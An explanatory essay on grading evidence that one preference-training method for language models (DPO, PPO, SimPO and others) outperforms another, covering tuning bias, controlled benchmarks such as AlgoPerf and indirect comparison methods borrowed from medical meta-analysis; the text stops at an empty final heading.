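# How to grade evidence that one alignment training method beats another

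## What it means to say that one training method beats another

Alignment training is the stage in which developers shape how a language model behaves, including whether it answers the question, what tone it uses and what it declines to do. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example that uses an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B produced George W. Bush's name, followed by rambling text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, which had undergone alignment training, produced only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

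Developers now combine several kinds of training after pretraining. Lambert lists imitation of example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. Preference training has produced especially many competing methods. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) implemented 51 algorithms in one codebase and ran 20 versions of one of them, DPO, side by side. Li notes that papers introducing new algorithms claim improvements, but each uses its own models, data and tests.

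### Supervised fine-tuning, PPO and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate chosen example answers. Given a prompt $x$, a model with weights $\theta$ assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to an answer $y$. Training reduces a number called the loss, which for each example is $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and falls as the example answer becomes more probable.

SFT data contain no information about which answers are worse. Preference data do: for each prompt there are two answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"), with the verdict coming from a person or from another model. The older way of using such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), begins by training a separate reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, which gives any answer a numerical score. Its loss is

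$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the preference data, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%, and if the first answer's reward is higher by 2, the chance is about 88%.

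Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights so as to make

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

as large as possible. The first part is the average reward, over prompts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over answers that the model itself writes. In the second part, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the model can drift towards strange answers on which the reward model's scores are unreliable.

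PPO, short for proximal policy optimisation, is the algorithm that usually does the maximising. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and its main idea is to take the climb in limited steps. Each step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

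For a language model, $t$ is the position of a token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the answer. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the outcome was after that token than expected. If the advantage is positive, raising the ratio improves the objective only until the ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the token's probability by more than a fifth in one step therefore brings no further improvement. In papers on preference training, "PPO" commonly means the whole procedure of using a reward model, a KL penalty and clipped steps.

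Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the same penalised objective and used a known result about its solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ drops out. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

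$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each fraction measures how much more or less probable an answer is after training than it was under the reference model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The expression inside the logarithm is then 0.80 with $\beta = 1$, but only 0.53 with $\beta = 0.1$. A low $\beta$ therefore leaves the loss high, and training keeps pushing the probabilities of the two answers apart.

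Settings such as $\beta$, $\epsilon$ and the learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) are called hyperparameters. The researcher chooses them before the run, and training does not change them.

Four DPO variants come up again and again:

- SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference model, divides each answer's log-probability by the answer's length, and asks the preferred answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$.
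- IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target, and so, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), does without the Bradley–Terry assumption.
- KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needs only single answers with a label of desirable or undesirable, where DPO needs pairs.
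- ORPO, which *ORPO* (2024) introduced, adds a preference term built on odds to the SFT loss, so that one stage of training without a reference model does both jobs.

Even shared symbols can have different effects in different papers. The IPO formula in Li's paper has a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$, while *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) scales the loss so that the target is $1/\beta$, which is twice as large for the same $\beta$.

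### Four meanings of "better"

Many of the scores in this literature are win rates, the percentage of test prompts on which a human or machine judge prefers the trained model's answer to a fixed opponent's. In AlpacaEval 2, a common test of 805 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. Researchers call the opponent the baseline, but they also use that word for the older method they compare a new one with, which in most papers on DPO variants is DPO. A model can have a win rate of 30% against GPT-4 Turbo and still have the highest score in a paper's table.

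Let $S_X(c, h, s)$ be method X's score under conditions $c$ (the starting model, the data and the test), with hyperparameters $h$ and random seed $s$. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed usually gives a slightly different model and score.

**Better in this run** means that one particular $S_X(c,h,s)$ was higher than one particular score for DPO. This is a statement about two trained models. It is often all a buyer needs, since a buyer uses the model and not the method.

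**Better on average over seeds** compares means over many values of $s$, with $c$ and $h$ as before. Li's comparison on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, supports this kind of claim. With a starting model of 1.5 billion parameters, IPO averaged 52.2% over three seeds and DPO averaged 49.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 points.

**Better when each method is well tuned** compares each method at the best $h$ that a fair search can find for it. Li's figures do not show which method is better in this sense, because Li deliberately gave the methods a common learning rate, and a common setting can suit one loss better than another. The published set-up also lists a $\beta$ of 0.1 and no separate value for SimPO, for which Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, DPO won about 61% of comparisons with human-written summaries and PPO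 57%, even though the team had not meaningfully tuned DPO's $\beta$. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, dispute that DPO is the stronger method. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates in each of their main scenarios, and found that with this tuning, advantages from earlier papers often disappeared.

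**Better over a stated range** lets $c$ vary over a named set of models, data and tasks. Whoever makes the claim also has to choose between "ahead everywhere in the range" and "ahead on average", since a method can lead on average without leading everywhere. Meng and colleagues describe SimPO's lead as consistent across their set-ups, which cover two model families of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from two starting points. SimPO does lead DPO on most of their measures, but on Arena-Hard, a test of 500 technical prompts, another variant, CPO, scored 22.6 to SimPO's 21.0 when both started from Mistral-Instruct. Ethayarajh and colleagues doubt that any method wins over the widest possible range. They conclude that no loss in the family they studied, which includes DPO and their own KTO, is universally superior.

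Abstracts rarely make clear which of these four claims is meant. "X outperforms DPO" could mean any of them, and the evidence may support only the narrowest.

### What goes into a score

A simple piece of bookkeeping shows why scores from different papers are hard to compare. Treat a reported score as a sum:

$$S = \mu + M + B + D + T + E + N.$$

Here $\mu$ is an overall average, and each other term is the amount that one factor adds to or subtracts from a given result: $M$ for the method, $B$ for the starting model, $D$ for the training data, $T$ for tuning, $E$ for the evaluation and $N$ for chance (noise). Most readers of a results table care about $M$, but the other terms can easily be larger.

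A method's score depends partly on the starting model. In Meng and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, DPO scores 15.1 in the set-up that begins with the plain pretrained Mistral and 26.8 in the one that begins with Mistral-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions. Before any preference training, the two starting models scored 8.4 and 17.1, so 8.7 points of the 11.7-point difference were already there. The data also differ, because the preference pairs in the second set-up use answers written by Mistral-Instruct. These scores are not enough to determine how much of the remaining 3 points is due to $D$.

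Schulman and colleagues' own tests of PPO show the effect of tuning clearly. Averaged over 21 runs across seven simulated robot tasks, PPO scored 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and 0.70 with $\epsilon = 0.3$, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the best result. Tuning an earlier stage can also affect the result. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) changed only the learning rate during SFT and kept SimPO's own settings fixed, and the SimPO scores rose by about 5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6 for Mistral. Those points count under $B$ if the study covers only the SimPO step, and under $T$ if it covers the whole pipeline.

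Evaluation includes the test questions, the opponent, the judge and the scoring rules. Rafailov and colleagues compared one batch of DPO summaries with PPO summaries and changed only the judge. GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries 47% of the time when its instructions asked which summary was better, and 54% when they also asked which was more concise. Human raters preferred them 58% of the time. Scores can also vary by chance. Li trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO under two random seeds and found a standard deviation of 2 points on GSM8K.

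Inside a single paper a good part of this disappears. If the authors train X and DPO from the same starting model, on the same data, and test both in the same way, then $\mu$, $B$, $D$ and $E$ are the same in both scores and subtraction removes them:

$$S_X - S_{\mathrm{DPO}} = (M_X - M_{\mathrm{DPO}}) + (T_X - T_{\mathrm{DPO}}) + (N_X - N_{\mathrm{DPO}}).$$

The effects of tuning and chance don't cancel when two methods are compared, because each method has its own settings and each run has its own random variation. Other factors cancel only if the experiment keeps them equal, which some methods make difficult. PPO, for instance, can learn from prompts that have no preference labels. It did so in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, while DPO used only the labelled pairs, so the two methods' training data was not quite the same.

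Subtracting a score in one paper from a score in another removes only $\mu$. When both papers include DPO, an intermediate option is to calculate each new method's gain over DPO within its own paper and then compare the gains.

| Term | Two scores in one paper | Two scores in different papers | Two gains over DPO in different papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | cancels | remains | cancels |
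| Data | cancels | remains | cancels |
| Evaluation | cancels | remains | cancels |
| Tuning | remains | remains | remains, for DPO as well |
| Chance | remains, from two results | remains, from two results | remains, from four results |

The last column assumes that each term contributes the same number of points whatever the others are. Sometimes that is nearly true. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO led DPO by 6.4 points in the set-up that started from plain Mistral and by 5.3 in the one that started from Mistral-Instruct. The lead changed by only 1.1 points between the two set-ups, while DPO's own score changed by 11.7.

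In the same table, though, the effects of the method and the starting model don't simply add. On Arena-Hard, DPO beat ORPO 10.4 to 7.0 when training started from plain Mistral, but lost 16.3 to 20.8 when it started from Mistral-Instruct. If the starting model simply added points, it would have added the same number to both methods and left the gap unchanged. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that part of the score depends on the combination of method and conditions and can't be removed by subtraction. The result also depends on the test, since DPO beat ORPO from both starting models on AlpacaEval 2.

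The swing is larger in Li's results, where SimPO lowered the GSM8K score of a 3-billion-parameter model by 3.8 points and raised that of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family by 10.0. Some of this probably comes from the scoring. Before Li's training, the smaller model scored 62.9% when the scorer accepted any answer format and 10.7% when it accepted only the prescribed one. Li calculated the 3.8-point drop from the stricter score. The swing may therefore reflect an interaction between method and answer format as much as one between method and model size.

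Changing only the performance measure can reverse the ranking of two methods. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with an older algorithm, ACER, and a third method on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 when the measure was average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 and PPO 19 when it was reward at the end of training.

Percentages also stop at 100, so the sum cannot hold everywhere. In Li's tests, the best method at 1.5 billion parameters added 26.8 points to a starting score of 31.2. The 7-billion-parameter model started at 75.8, so the same gain would have taken it to 102.6.

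### An invented example

The following numbers are made up. Two papers test new methods on the same benchmark, and both include DPO.

| | New method | DPO | Gain over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | X: 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Paper B | Y: 34 | 31 | 3 |

Y's headline score is 4 points higher than X's, but X's gain is 2 points larger than Y's.

Raw scores favor Y while gains over DPO favor X because DPO scored 6 points higher in paper B than in paper A. Since the method is the same, that difference must come from the starting model, the data, the tuning, the evaluation or luck. X improved on DPO by 2 points more than Y did, but Y was compared with a DPO score 6 points higher, so Y's raw score is 4 points higher.

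Comparing gains is an indirect way to compare the two new methods. Even ignoring standard errors, it works only if the gains do not depend on the conditions under which they were measured, and if DPO was tuned equally well relative to the new method in both papers. If a proper search in paper A would have raised DPO from 25 to 27, X's gain would shrink to 3 and the two new methods would be tied.

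## The case for trusting only controlled head-to-head studies

In the invented example, X's gain depended on how well paper A had tuned DPO. The team that introduces a method also trains the older method it has to beat, and that team has the most to lose from a proper search for the older method's best settings. On the strictest view of the evidence, nobody can therefore rank separately published gains. On that view, only a study that treats every method alike, whether one team runs it or many teams follow one set of rules, can support a ranking.

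Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* about optimisers, the algorithms that work out each change to a network's weights. They cite a list of well over a hundred. The main evidence for an optimiser usually comes from the paper that introduces it, which they call a conflict of interest. Even an honest researcher may pick a learning-rate schedule that suits the new method and never find out whether it suits the baseline. They add that careless experiments take the least effort and tend to produce the most impressive results.

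In one of their experiments, they tuned AdamW, a standard optimiser, over a narrow range of settings and then over a wider range that contained it. They drew 100 settings from each range and simulated a researcher who tries only 20. The narrow range gave the better median result on all eight tasks. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the wide one. If the two ranges had belonged to different optimisers, a paper could have reported that one-point difference as progress.

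Training length can mislead in the same way. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW for a run of 233,333 steps and again for 186,666, and the median errors were 22.6% and 22.7%. The second run was 20% shorter only because they had chosen a shorter length. A new method tuned for speed will therefore look fast beside an older result tuned for accuracy with ample training time.

### Two fields that checked

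Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same class close together, which is useful for image search. Its two classic losses, both from 2006, are the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, and the triplet loss, which trains the network to place an image closer to a match than to a non-match. Many later papers reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss and nearly 50% over the triplet loss.

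In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) examined the source of the gains reported in metric learning papers. Some of the low baseline scores seem to come from a single 2016 paper, whose code used only a small fraction of the available pairs and triplets and set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Most later papers copied those scores instead of training the old losses themselves. One widely cited paper also compared its own ResNet50 results with other people's GoogleNet results, although ResNet50 scored 48.7% on CUB200, a set of bird photographs, before any metric learning, and GoogleNet scored 41.1%. Most papers also had no validation set (data kept out of training for choosing settings) and tuned directly on the test set.

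In the re-run, Musgrave and colleagues tested 13 losses, plus a variant of one with a special way of picking pairs, all with the same network, optimiser, batch size and image processing. They tuned each loss with 50 rounds of Bayesian search, which uses the results so far to pick the next settings to try. In each round they split the training classes into four parts and trained four times, each time holding out a different part to check the result. They then trained ten times with the best settings and tested on classes not used in the search. The scores below are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belongs to the right class.

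| Loss | CUB200 | Cars196 | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive (2006) | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet (2006) | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Best newer loss | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

Even the best newer loss on each dataset now led the contrastive loss by less than 5% in relative terms, except on CUB200, where the contrastive loss came first. The best newer losses led the triplet loss by 5% to 8%.

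Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend since 2006 as relatively flat, which is fair for this measure, but some differences remained. On Cars196, the 95% intervals of the contrastive loss and the best newer loss are far apart. On a stricter measure that also accounts for how the other near neighbours are ordered, the best loss on Cars196 led by 13%.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, got similar treatment. A GAN trains two networks against each other: a generator produces images, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017 there were many variants, most of which changed the loss. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven on four image datasets. All but one used the same architecture, and the exception had a network of about the same size. For each variant and dataset they tried 100 random settings, then trained the best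 one 50 more times with different seeds. All this took about 6.85 years of computing on one graphics processor (GPU). The score was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Here are three of the variants, with NS GAN as the original one:

| Variant | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
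| NS GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most variants reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beats NS GAN. But their average scores differ more than this conclusion suggests. WGAN is ahead of NS GAN on all four datasets. Its lead on MNIST is far smaller than the variation between seeds, but on CelebA it is 13.7 points, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 3.3. No single ranking holds across all four datasets, since WGAN GP has the worst score of the three on MNIST and the best on CelebA.

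Lucic and colleagues also found that a weaker variant with a large search could beat a stronger one with a small search, so a paper's best score is weak evidence unless the reader knows how many settings were tried. They recommend reporting the spread of best scores that a method reaches at a stated budget. *StudioGAN* (2022) later brought 30 existing GANs into one software library and found that StyleGAN2 tended to make more varied images than BigGAN, but of lower quality.

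### AlgoPerf

In both re-runs, a small team tuned other people's methods after the fact. Dahl and colleagues wanted a standing competition whose rules everyone knows beforehand. Their benchmark, AlgoPerf, measures how long an optimiser takes to train a network to a set standard.

The benchmark has eight workloads, each consisting of a dataset, a model, a loss and a target score. They cover image classification, speech recognition, translation and other tasks. One is to train ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs until its validation error falls to 22.569%, within about 17.5 hours. To set such targets, Dahl and colleagues tried 200 settings for each of four standard optimisers, re-ran the best combination with 20 seeds and took the median. Every entry runs on the same type of machine and is timed until the model reaches the target.

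Entrants control only how the algorithm starts, how it updates the weights, how it selects training data and how large its batches are. The model, the data processing and the evaluation code stay fixed. This prevents an entrant from improving the model and attributing the gain to the optimiser.

Tuning is limited too. In one of two divisions, the entrant submits a single search range for all eight workloads, or a fixed list of settings. The organisers try a set number of settings from it and keep the fastest. They do this five times and use the median. The original design allowed 20 settings, but the first competition's organisers cut that to five. In the other division, called self-tuning, any tuning must happen during the timed run, and the time limit is three times as long.

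To combine the workloads, let $r_{s,w}$ be entry $s$'s time on workload $w$ divided by the fastest entry's time on it. The official score is the area under a curve showing the share of workloads on which $r_{s,w}$ is below each value from 1 to 4. For $n$ workloads this works out to

$$B_s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{w} \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{4 - r_{s,w}}{3}\Big).$$

The fastest entry on a workload scores 1, an entry that takes twice as long scores 2/3, and one that misses the target or takes more than four times as long scores 0. An entry can also lose its score by failing on a slightly altered version of the workload, which the organisers pick only after entries close.

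*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from 10 teams. Distributed Shampoo won the division with outside tuning and was on average about 28% faster than the baseline, a well-tuned relative of Adam. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning division by about 8% and was the only entry there to beat the baseline.

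No entry reached the target on every workload, and five entries were fastest on at least one. Distributed Shampoo won because it rarely failed, although it was fastest on only two of the eight workloads and took more than twice as long as the fastest entry on translation. An average of the speed-ups would have hidden the failures. By that average, an entry called CASPR Adaptive came third although it had a valid time on only half of the workloads. Even under equal conditions, the winner depends on how the organisers combine the results, and AlgoPerf's formula is designed to reward consistency.

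*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports a later self-tuning leaderboard that ranks entries by clock time. The paper then examines how the order changes when the targets are easier or when entries are ranked by training steps instead of time.

### What has to be equal

For two alignment methods, the strict view comes down to a short list.

| Condition | What a fair study holds equal |
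|---|---|
| Starting model | The same weights, after the same SFT |
| Data | The same prompts and the same preference labels |
| Tuning effort | The same number of trials or the same compute, with search ranges that suit the budget |
| Compute | The same hardware and limit, counting every stage of each method |
| Stopping rule | One rule for when to stop and which saved model to keep, using validation data and never the test set |
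| Evaluation | The same test prompts, opponent, judge and scoring rules |

If the study measures time, code quality also belongs on the list. Kasimbeg and colleagues accepted entries in two frameworks, PyTorch and JAX. Without careful work on the PyTorch code, the same workload could run up to 60% slower in one framework than in the other.

A comparison of PPO and DPO cannot hold everything equal, because PPO needs a reward model and fresh answers from the model in training, and DPO uses neither. AlgoPerf does not directly address this problem, because Dahl and colleagues left out reinforcement learning on the grounds that it might need fundamentally different methods and evaluation. But their rule for what an entrant may change applies here fairly well. Whatever a developer could apply to any task belongs to the method, and everything else stays fixed. For instance, they let entrants choose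 the batch size, partly because different algorithms need different amounts of memory.

Under that rule, PPO can use a reward model as long as the model is trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, and the compute used to train and tune it counts toward PPO's total. PPO can also generate new answers during training if the time this takes is counted. A reward model that someone else trained on a much larger set of preferences would break the rule, because PPO would then learn from labels that weren't used to train DPO.

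It is harder to decide whether a controlled study should remove extra unlabelled prompts, which PPO used in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test. Removing them shows which method gets more out of the labelled pairs, while keeping them shows which method works better for a developer who has both kinds of data. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can have different winners.

Equal tuning effort is also ambiguous when one method needs more compute per run. Suppose one PPO run uses as much compute as four DPO runs. PPO then gets four times the compute if each method has 20 trials, but only five trials to DPO's 20 if each has the same compute. PPO also has more settings to search. Lucic and colleagues faced the same imbalance among GANs and did not correct for it, because a practitioner would face it too. That is reasonable if the claim is about which method a developer with a given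 budget should use. A claim about how good PPO can get needs a larger search.

### Objections and replies

Controlled studies take a lot of compute. The first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,240 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, or more than five and a half years on one such machine, even after the number of trials was cut from 20 to five. Tuning each method separately also multiplies the compute needed in alignment training. Li compared 20 versions of DPO using a common learning rate, and trying just five settings for each version would have taken five times as many runs.

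Supporters of controlled studies reply that a comparison run with little compute may settle nothing. When Lucic and colleagues simulated small search budgets, no difference between the GANs was statistically significant. To save compute, Kasimbeg and colleagues propose dropping the altered workloads and repeating each measurement three times instead of five. The second change alone would reduce computing by 40%. This answers the objection for a field that can share one large study, but it doesn't help a small group with a new method and a few GPUs.

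A second complaint is that such studies cover few settings. Lucic and colleagues used essentially one architecture and say that methods might differ more on larger ones. AlgoPerf's first eight workloads included a translation model but no general-purpose language model or preference training, so its results are not direct evidence about alignment methods.

Kasimbeg and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the choice of workloads. When they removed each workload in turn and recomputed the scores, the winners stayed the same in all but one case. When they scored entries on a preselected subset of three workloads, however, the order changed substantially. Eight varied workloads therefore seem to have been enough to identify a winner among those entries, while three were too few. A controlled study of preference training that covers two models and one dataset is closer to the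 three-workload case. It can rank methods under those conditions, but it doesn't show whether the ranking holds elsewhere. People who trust only controlled studies should accept that limit, though it leaves them with much narrower claims than most developers want.

The most serious worry about controlled studies is bias, because whoever runs one chooses the settings for every method. In Musgrave and colleagues' re-run, the shared batch size of 32 put a loss called FastAP last on CUB200. When they raised the batch size to 256, FastAP caught up with the rest.

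Two side-by-side comparisons can contradict each other. Dahl and colleagues report that Wilson and colleagues (2017) found that Adam and similar optimisers did much worse on new data than gradient descent with momentum. Choi and colleagues (2019) replied that this happened only because Wilson's team had tuned only a constant learning rate and left two of Adam's other settings at their defaults. When Choi's team tuned all of Adam's settings and used a falling learning rate, Adam did as well as gradient descent with momentum or slightly better.

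A competition solves part of this problem, because entrants tune their own methods and have a strong incentive to do it well. But the organisers still choose the workloads, targets and scoring formula, and in AlgoPerf some of them also competed. Several people who co-wrote the competition analysis had submitted entries, and one was on the winning Distributed Shampoo team.

MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, anticipated the problem. Its rules allowed a cash prize only if a competing entry whose authors shared no affiliation with the working group's chairs also beat the baseline. It paid $25,000 in the outside tuning category and nothing in the self-tuning category, where several competing entries had such ties.

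When a team re-tunes other people's alignment methods, the inventors aren't there to say how their methods should be tuned. The nearest substitute is for them to publish that guidance in advance. Kasimbeg and colleagues ask that every paper on a new training algorithm recommend a search range and a tuning procedure, ideally one that adapts to the user's budget. A later team could then use the inventor's range instead of guessing, and an inventor whose method lost could not blame the team's choice of range.

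## The case for combining separate studies through a shared baseline

A developer who has to pick a training method this month can't wait for a controlled study of every candidate. Doctors often face the same problem when two drugs for a disease have each beaten a placebo in several trials but no one has tested them against each other. Medical statisticians have rules for combining the results of such trials and for deciding how far to trust the combined result. If those rules carry over to training methods, separate papers that each include DPO as a baseline can help a developer choose between methods that no one has compared directly.

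### Subtracting one gain from another

The usual method comes from *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997), by Bucher and colleagues. They warn against directly comparing patients who got drug X in one set of trials with patients who got drug Y in another. A randomised trial assigns its patients to drug or placebo at random, so the groups within it start out alike. Patients in different trials may differ in many ways, so comparing them directly loses the benefit of randomisation. It is the same mistake to compare one training method's raw score of 30 in one paper with another method's 34 in a different paper.

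Bucher's method keeps each comparison inside its own study. Let $G_X$ be X's gain over the shared baseline in paper A and $G_Y$ be Y's gain over it in paper B. The estimate of X's lead over Y is

$$\hat d_{XY} = G_X - G_Y, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat d_{XY}) = \mathrm{Var}(G_X) + \mathrm{Var}(G_Y).$$

When one study's gain is subtracted from the other's, the variances of the two gains add, because the studies' chance errors are independent and are as likely to reinforce each other as to cancel.

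In the invented example, X gained 5 points over DPO and Y gained 3, so X's estimated lead over Y is 2 points. Suppose each gain has a standard error of 1.5 points, meaning chance typically moves it by about that much. The variance of the estimated lead is then $1.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 4.5$, which makes its standard error about 2.1 points. The 95% interval runs from about −2.2 to 6.2, so X may be well ahead of Y or slightly behind it.

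Suppose paper A tuned DPO badly, and a proper search would have raised DPO's score by 3 points, from 25 to 28. X's gain shrinks from 5 to 2, and the estimate becomes −1, which puts Y ahead. The standard error is still 2.1 because it measures only chance, so a reader couldn't detect the problem from the calculation.

More generally, if poor tuning lowered DPO's score by $b_A$ points in paper A and $b_B$ points in paper B, the indirect estimate is wrong by $b_A - b_B$. Equal losses cancel out in this comparison. If DPO had lost 3 points in both papers, both gains would be 3 points too large and X's lead over Y would still be 2. The method requires the shared baseline to be equally well tuned in both papers, which is less strict than requiring perfect tuning but hard to check.

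Indirect evidence is also expensive. To bring the standard error of 2.1 down to the 1.5 of a single head-to-head study, both gains would need half their present variance, which takes two studies of each. Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, give this as a general rule: four equally large trials, two on each side, match one direct trial. The rate is worse if the two sides are uneven. With $n_X$ trials on one side and $n_Y$ on the other, the indirect evidence is worth

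$$\frac{n_X\, n_Y}{n_X + n_Y}$$

direct trials. If ten papers had compared X with DPO and only one had compared Y with DPO, all eleven would be worth slightly less than one head-to-head study.

That lopsided case matters for training methods because a new method may have been tested against DPO only in the paper that introduced it. Mills, Ghement and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons*, simulated similar cases, with 5,000 sets of trials for each combination of conditions. They let the drugs' true effects vary from trial to trial and counted how often Bucher's 95% interval contained the right answer. When the effects varied a lot and one side had a single trial, the interval contained the right answer in only 74% to 88% of simulations. With five trials on the side with fewer trials, the rate was about 90% to 93%.

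Adding trials to the better-studied side didn't help. In one set of conditions, coverage fell from 81% to 76% as that side went from 5 trials to 100. A single trial gives no information about how much trials differ from one another, so its standard error leaves that variation out. Adding trials to the better-studied side narrows the interval but doesn't account for the missing variation.

### Transitivity

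The subtraction is valid only if X would have gained as much over DPO under paper B's conditions as it did in paper A. Chaimani, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Undertaking network meta-analyses*, call this requirement transitivity. They define it to mean that the sets of trials are similar, on average, in all important effect modifiers, which are factors that could change the size of the effect.

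In one example, some trials of dietary advice compare a dietitian with a doctor and others compare a dietitian with a nurse, so the dietitian is the shared baseline for comparing doctors with nurses. If patients saw the dietitian once a week in the first set of trials and once a month in the second, the baseline is two different treatments under the same name. The same problem arises when one study uses an under-tuned DPO as its baseline and another uses a well-tuned DPO.

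Chaimani and colleagues also suggest imagining one trial that could assign the same patients to any of the treatments. If such a trial makes no sense, the treatments don't belong in one network. For training methods, the equivalent would be one team applying every method to the same starting model with the same data. A dataset of single labelled answers would fail this test, since KTO can use it and DPO can't.

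Some of Meng and colleagues' Arena-Hard scores make it possible to check an indirect comparison against a direct one. ORPO scored 3.4 points less than DPO when both started from plain Mistral, and SimPO scored 4.7 points more than DPO when both started from Mistral-Instruct. If two separate papers had reported only these comparisons, Bucher's subtraction would put SimPO 8.1 points ahead of ORPO. But Meng's team also trained ORPO from Mistral-Instruct, and SimPO led by 0.2 points there, 21.0 to 20.8. For a developer who starts from that model, the indirect estimate is wrong by almost 8 points, even though one team ran everything and used the same test throughout.

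In practice, readers can compare only the effect modifiers that someone has identified and reported. Overall ratings of similarity are a poor substitute. In *Overall similarity and consistency assessment scores are not sufficiently accurate*, Xiong, Parekh-Bhurke and colleagues (2013) found that such ratings were not accurate enough at predicting which indirect estimates would disagree with direct ones.

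Chaimani and colleagues therefore class indirect comparisons as observational evidence, even when every trial in them is randomised. Each trial assigns patients to drugs at random, but researchers don't choose at random which drugs to compare. The problem is probably worse for training methods, because a method's inventors choose the conditions of their own test.

### How well direct and indirect estimates agree

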